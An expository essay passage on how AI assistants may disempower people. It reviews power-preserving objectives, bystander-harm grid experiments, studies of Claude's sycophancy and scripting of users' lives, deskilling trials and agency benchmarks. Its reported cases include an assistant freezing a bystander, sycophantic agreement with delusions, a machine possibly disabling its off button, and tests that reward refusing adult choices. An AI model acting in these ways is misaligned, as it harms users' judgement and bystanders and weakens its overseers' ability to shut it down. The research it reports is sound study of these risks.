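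Whether this would preserve Ana's skills depends heavily on how long a failure lasts. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1, each evening carries a penalty of 1 divided by the sum of squares in the table, and the machine tries to keep the total penalty low. The penalty is 0.25 for an evening with the machine working. For an evening without it, the penalty is 0.31 if Ana has kept her skills and 0.61 if she has lost them. If she can keep them only when the machine leaves some of the work to her, and this lowers her chance of a good dinner or tidy accounts from 1 to 0.95, the penalty for each evening with the machine rises to 0.263. Preserving her skills then lowers the total penalty only if the machine predicts that it will be out of action on more than about 4% of evenings.

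A failure rate of 1% a night falls short of that if every breakdown lasts one evening, so the machine would let her skills decline. If the first breakdown is permanent, the machine gives evenings without it about half the total weight, and her skills are well worth preserving. Designers who wanted to protect Ana would therefore have to make the machine assume long failures, even if real ones were short.

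They would also have to include the loss of skill through disuse in the machine's model. Otherwise the model would predict that Ana could still cook perfectly well after ten years of being served. Even with an accurate model, the machine could prepare for its own failure without involving her, by filling the freezer or arranging for a second machine to take over. Such a backup would protect her dinners, and the woman who has disliked cooking for fifty years would prefer it to lessons. A second machine would be little use if both ran on the same company's servers, and the first would plan for that only if its model allowed for both failing at once.

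People get no practice from a failure that an AI only predicts. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) simulated real failures in a model where, as in Huang and Vishnoi's, people lose skill as they delegate. With a very capable and perfectly reliable AI, average skill settled at 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the AI was unavailable 25% of the time, skill settled at 0.346, because each outage forced people to do the work themselves. This result follows largely from the model's equations, and Park and colleagues describe the model's sharp threshold as a hypothesis. Still, it shows why real failures differ from predicted ones. Ana would have to cook if her assistant really broke down every fourth evening, but an assistant that only predicted breakdowns would still have to decide to let her.

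A more direct approach is to make learning part of the objective. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes this for shared control, where a person and a machine steer together, as in performance driving. The system guides people towards situations they can learn from while keeping their performance high, and it doesn't need a detailed model of how its help affects their learning. This suits somebody who wants to become a better driver, but using it in Ana's kitchen without her agreement would be another version of the compulsory cooking lessons.

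*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) suggests a more selective aim, "governable dependence". People may depend on a machine as long as the dependence is visible, suits their role and leaves them the abilities they still need, such as contesting a decision or recovering from a failure. For Ana, this points towards the narrow minimum of abilities suggested earlier for full care, including knowing how to cancel. Goal-attainment power cannot single out these abilities because it counts every goal on the list equally.

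Heitzig and Potham also consider designing the machine to assume a small chance that it will become permanently corrupted and work to reduce people's power. Every password and key it held would then be a potential danger, so it would have a reason to leave Ana in charge of her bank account and front door. It should also have a reason to let people remove it, contrary to the earlier result, because a way to destroy a corrupted machine is valuable. These reasons would be stronger if the assumed chance of corruption were higher, but the machine would do very little to help if that chance were too high, and might still disable the button if it were too low.

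### One person's last bit of choice

So far we have considered only Ana's power. A machine that serves many people can also take power from one person to give others more. The aggregate *P* limits this, most strictly when that person has little power left.

Suppose Ana and a neighbour each have 1 bit of power, enough to choose between two certain outcomes, and ξ is 1. Their powerlessness adds up to ½ + ½ = 1. If the machine takes away Ana's last choice, she alone contributes 1, so no gain in the neighbour's power can bring the total back down to 1 and offset her loss.

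With two neighbours, the protection fails. The three of them start with a total of 1.5. If Ana drops to 0 bits and each neighbour rises to 3, the total falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. In general, Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to *k* other people who start with 1 bit each can never outweigh the loss of one person's last bit, as long as

*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 2 the protection holds against three other people, and with ξ = 3 against seven. To protect Ana against the combined gains of a million people, ξ would have to be about 20.

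People with more options get less protection. For ξ = 1, the 2025 paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives examples in which the machine may take one option from someone who has many if it gives two to someone equally well off, or five to someone with twice as many. The better off the recipient is, the more options they must gain to make up for the loss.

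Raising ξ would protect individuals against larger crowds, but it would focus the machine almost entirely on whoever had the least power. If one person were so ill that help could do little for them, the machine might still spend most of its effort on tiny gains for that person. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone is entitled to decide at least some matters for themselves.

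The comparison with rights overstates the similarity, because a right covers a particular matter, while a bit of power can come from any choice. If a machine made every important decision in Ana's life but let her choose between two soups, she would still have her last bit. The rule would protect that choice as firmly as somebody else's last say over where to live. A designer could protect something closer to a right by measuring power separately in each of Begon's areas of control and applying the limit to each one, though somebody would have to define the areas.

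Counting everyone also leaves out the power people have over each other. One of Ana's neighbours might gain the option to buy her house or outvote her on the parish council. The machine would account for the effects on her if its model predicted them, but Heitzig and Potham leave this kind of influence to later work.

### When helping the user harms a bystander

Most assistants work for one customer and aren't instructed to consider anyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and three colleagues at the University of Washington studied how this affects bystanders. Their example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that other teams can't find anywhere to meet. The assistant can do this without intending harm, because its objective doesn't account for the other teams' lost flexibility.

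Yang and colleagues' test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander, both path-planning programs, each head for a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. The assistant learns by trial and error to help only the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment over the next three steps or by inferring the user's goal and helping with it. They count a bystander as disempowered if its actions influence later states less than they would with an assistant that acted at random.

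They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the floor | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

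The rates measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much. Since the definition counts any fall, an assistant with no overall tendency to harm bystanders might still reduce their influence in about half the layouts, so the rates near 50% are weak evidence of a general danger. The layouts were also atypical, because the program that generated them boxed the user in and put the spare boxes away from the bystander's route.

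The bottom row is much more informative because only the assistant's objective differed, while the layouts and its abilities stayed the same. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated those movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random, so freezing the bystander brought the assistant less benefit. Giving an assistant more abilities made the choice of objective matter more, but did not always make the assistant more harmful.

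Bystanders also lost out in less dramatic ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner with a box blocking the way out. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but the user never had a goal in that corner, so it left the bystander trapped.

One possible remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 further layouts, in which people had to collect a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106 layouts, the bystander had more influence under the joint objective than with the user-only assistant, and in the other 48% there was no significant change. Bystanders reached their goals more often,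 but users reached theirs significantly less often.

A plain sum counts each bit equally, whoever has it, so it would allow an assistant to take a bystander's last choice if the user gained enough. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would make that harder to justify, but these experiments don't test it. They measured influence over the next few steps instead of the ability to attain goals, and gave both people equal weight. Any such objective also needs a model of what each bystander can do, which a household assistant will rarely have for the neighbours. Somebody also has to set the weights, and a company that sells assistants to users has little commercial reason to weight users and bystanders equally.

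## What AI assistance does to people's abilities and judgement

Most of the assistants in those experiments served simulated people on small grids. Real people already use general-purpose chatbots, which developers train partly on ratings from users. If the pampered-pet worry applies to these chatbots, we would expect people to be pleased with help that leaves them less able to do things or make up their own minds.

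Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates two quantities that matter here. *Y* is the quality of what a person produces with AI help, and *K* is what the same person can do once the AI is gone. Over a period of use, the change in ability is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

where *K*₀ is the ability before and *K*₁ the ability afterwards. In Ana's house, *Y* is the dinner and *K* is how well she could have cooked it herself.

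*Y* can go up while *K* goes down, because the tiresome parts of a task are often the useful practice. People learn durably by recalling things, checking their own work and correcting their mistakes. An assistant that does this for them removes the practice. A beginner then never acquires the skill, and someone who already has it may lose it through disuse, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

### A recommender that narrows what people choose

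Relying on a machine can also change what people want to do. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) simulates a person who repeatedly chooses among four options. At first, the AI only observed the choices and their rewards. The options paid 1, 4, 10 and 100 points, with chances of success of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each was worth 1 point on average. The AI updated its estimates of the options' values after each reward. Over 10,000 steps, it rated the four options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. These ratings differed even though the options were equally good, because luck moved the AI's estimates of the riskier ones up and down.

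In the next simulation, random outside influences changed how much the person valued each option, but the person still chose all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever option it expected the person to value most, and they assumed that the AI's advice slightly changed those values. The AI's influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but the person ended up choosing a single option.

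Such a small influence can matter because it keeps pushing in the same direction. Ten thousand random pushes, some up and some down, typically add up to about 100 times the size of one push. Ten thousand pushes in one direction, each 1/200 as large, add up to about half that total.

The person also collected more reward than without the AI, so a satisfaction score would have risen as their choices narrowed. An AI with access only to the person's original values still narrowed their choices, but by less. A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift any value kept the choices varied, although Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial.

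The simulation's result largely follows from its designers' assumptions that advice makes an option more attractive and that the person never gets bored. The simulation also models shrinking wants better than shrinking capabilities. The other three options were still available, but the person had stopped choosing them, much like someone with an adaptive preference. In real life, the person might then also lose the unused options that depend on skill.

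### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are untrue to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland, their value judgements by pressing them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or their actions by drafting a public comment that misstates their position.

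A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential* for disempowerment, which they rated none, mild, moderate or severe. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs severe when the AI confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, they rated it severe when a user systematically left moral questions to the AI, and for actions, when a user handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

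One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Anthropic's own summary gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
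| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found the most risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Rates were also higher when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

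In the worrying conversations about beliefs, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already thought, sometimes including elaborate stories of persecution. In those about values, it judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In those about actions, it often wrote complete scripts. Some users asked it for every message to a romantic interest, and it gave them exact wording, emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying.

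Users usually asked for this help and seldom resisted it. Most of these cases would therefore have occurred even with an assistant that waits to be asked, as Ana's on-request assistant does. If Ana asked it before every visit what to say to her sick friend, it could take over the friendship as thoroughly as full care took over her kitchen.

### Ratings before and after people act

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether beliefs, value judgements or actions were at risk.

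The pattern changed when the transcript suggested that the harm had happened. Ratings were below average when people seemed to have adopted value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

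The low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers often identified these cases because the user expressed regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly. The researchers also compared different conversations, so the ratings don't show that the same people changed their minds. The high ratings don't have the problem with regret, and they matter more for training, because a developer who rewarded a model for thumbs up could be rewarding the behaviour that put users' judgement at risk.

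Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the full set, so the reward model didn't reduce the problem, though it also didn't make it much worse, as raw ratings might have done.

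Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months. People discussed risky topics more often, and the rate also increased within those topics. Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much Claude changed and how much its users did. For example, as models improve, fewer people may send feedback about basic errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the total.

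### What chat logs leave out

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who follows bad advice may never come back to mention it. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. They can't tell from the logs what would have happened without Claude, since a friend might have been just as quick to agree that a user's partner is manipulative.

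A larger gap is that Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is their example of a loss that doesn't count. By this definition, Ana could ask for dinner every night for two years without any conversation counting against the assistant. The low rates in the table are therefore not evidence that people are keeping their abilities.

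Other usage data have the same limitation. Fan discusses a study of 574,740 student conversations with Claude. In nearly half of them, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. The logs could look the same whether a student skipped the learning or already knew the material and wanted to save time.

### Tests with the AI taken away

Experiments can measure *K* directly by giving AI to randomly chosen participants and later testing everyone without it. The table shows several trials that Fan reviews.

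| Participants | Role of the AI | Result without AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school pupils learning mathematics, in three groups | Standard GPT-4 | 17% lower |
| | GPT-4 set up to give hints | No detectable difference |
| Software developers learning an unfamiliar library | Help with the task | 17% lower |
| 120 people, tested by surprise after 45 days | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower |
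| 211 people taking a supervised test | Assistant for studying | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| 968 people practising empathic communication | Assessed and guided their attempts | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

Bastani and colleagues' trial with pupils shows most clearly how *Y* and *K* can diverge. While they still had the AI, pupils using standard GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than those without it, and pupils using a version that gave hints did 127% better. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both versions a success. But the exam showed that the standard version had left pupils worse off, while the hint version had done no detectable harm.

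*When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 paper on competitive programmers, reports that in a trial of 52 developers by Shen and Tamkin, those who delegated the work to the AI got the lowest scores. Using AI did not save the developers in the trial a significant amount of time either.

Even brief help from AI can make people less persistent and worse at solving problems on their own. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. About half could get solutions from an AI by typing "answer?", until the researchers took it away. This group then did worse on the remaining problems and was less persistent. Fan reports that across all the trials, which had 1,222 participants, unaided performance was about 0.42 standard deviations lower after AI help. The harm was concentrated among people who had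 asked for solutions rather than hints.

The gains in the table are also real. In Contractor and Reyes's trial with 211 people, most of the improvement lasted at least a week. It was concentrated among participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In the trial on empathic communication, participants did the practising themselves and the AI commented on their attempts.

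Several studies from the second half of 2026 found no clear effect either way. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), access to an AI assistant did not significantly lower later test scores, although the more often people requested complete answers, the worse they tended to do. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students in a course on mathematical proof who got AI support earlier scored higher on homework but not significantly higher on an exam without AI.

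Because participants chose how to use the AI, these results don't establish that asking for answers destroys skill or that asking for explanations builds it, though both may be true. People who are struggling may ask for more answers. In the proof course, students with less confidence in their own ability used the chatbot more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants also chose whether to ask for help. Those who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

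The trial with pupils is better evidence on this point because Bastani and colleagues assigned the two versions of GPT-4 at random. *AI Cosmos* (2026) also compared designs, in a trial with 54 learners. The learners who gained most used an assistant that didn't give complete solutions and came with a workbench for writing and running code. They did better than learners whose assistant had the same restriction but no workbench, so having something to practise with may matter as much as withholding answers. The trial doesn't seem to have included a group without AI, so it can't show whether any version was better than ordinary study.

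Withholding too much help also has drawbacks. Fan reviews a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of revising their work were nearly three times as high for those who got direct feedback as for those who got only questions to reflect on. Many beginners didn't know what to do with the questions.

These results support giving hints to people who want to learn. But if Ana has asked for dinner, giving her a hint instead would be a small version of the compulsory cooking lesson. The trials also lasted weeks or months at most, and most tested whether people acquired a new skill, whereas Ana would be losing one she has had for fifty years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that recent experiments on learning and programming do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill.

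### Endoscopists after routine AI use

Doctors who already know their job are a closer comparison. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

In a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. If this drop reflects a loss of skill, doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients in every 100.

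The study had no control group, so something other than the AI may explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in a comment for the UK's Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have found less because they were busier.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, got a different result in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

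| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, after the researchers adjusted the inexperienced group's results for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding ratio in Poland was 0.69, and a fall that large is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian result. But the two studies counted different growths, and most of the Norwegian doctors used the AI for only about 100 to 300 procedures each.

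A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though it covered only six doctors. Together, these studies don't establish that routine AI use erodes an expert's skill. They also concern a tool that points things out while the doctor does the procedure. Ana's full-care assistant leaves her nothing to do, so its effect on her skills could be much larger.

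### Testing the assistants themselves

Testing how an assistant behaves is quicker than following its users for years. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) wrote *HumanAgencyBench*, a set of tests for six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's agency. One language model generated 500 user messages for each kind, and another marked the replies by deducting points from 10. For example, when a student asked for guidance without the answer, an assistant that gave the answer anyway lost 7 points. The table gives the average for 25 models.

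| Behaviour | What the tests look for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Does the assistant ask for crucial missing information? | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Does it accept an unusual value, such as caring more about palindromes than money? | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Does it point out a false statement without being asked? | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Does it leave a major life decision to the user? | 39.2% |
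| Encouraging learning | Does it guide a student without giving the answer? | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Does it decline to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser? | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at accepting unusual values, where they scored 25.1%. Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. The latest four scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, while many older ones scored under 10%. But Claude's scores for social boundaries fell from around 90% in the 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the next. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score for encouraging learning, 62.0%, compared with 42.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Developers have since replaced all these models.

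Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the scores as a target. This advice makes sense because the tests reward behaviour that usually protects agency, whether or not a particular user wants that protection. An assistant with full marks would refuse to make an important decision even for an adult who had explained why they wanted it to. It might also refuse to run the household of a woman who has disliked cooking for fifty years.

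Each test also consists of a single message and reply. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes longer simulated conversations with ten newer models, in which a simulated user keeps pressing for something the assistant should resist. In one conversation, the assistant first asked for a student's own ideas but ended up writing the whole essay. In another, it gave a balanced view of a job offer, then told the user to turn it down when pressed.

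Models did worst on learning among ImpactBench's 14 areas. They showed the desirable behaviour in 45.9% of those tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3%. In the next weakest area, agency and purpose, the corresponding figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. These were stress tests, so models should do better in everyday use. MIT Media Lab also notes that passing a test of whether a model supports agency doesn't show that its users become more autonomous.

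### What a developer's rules would have to cover

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often use such documents to generate training data. A rule to respect autonomy, care about well-being or avoid encouraging dependence can improve a model's answers, but it becomes a capability standard only if somebody also checks what users can still do without the model and counts any lost ability as a failure, even when the users are satisfied.

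Anthropic's response to the disempowerment study shows how far this is from current practice. The company's safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and it acknowledges that they may miss patterns that build up over time. It wants to study individual users over longer periods and teach people to recognise when they are handing over their judgement. It also says that making Claude flatter users less won't be enough, because users often give up decisions voluntarily.

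Studying users over time would help, but what the developer learns also depends on what it looks for. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them however good its intentions. They therefore care mainly about whether people's beliefs, judgements and actions are sound and their own, and only indirectly about what people are able to do. By that test, Ana's informed decision to give up cooking would not count as a loss, but sending her friend a letter that the assistant wrote and she hadn't read might. A developer using this test would respect her choice of full care better than one that required her to keep cooking, but would get no warning if she lost the skill without choosing to.
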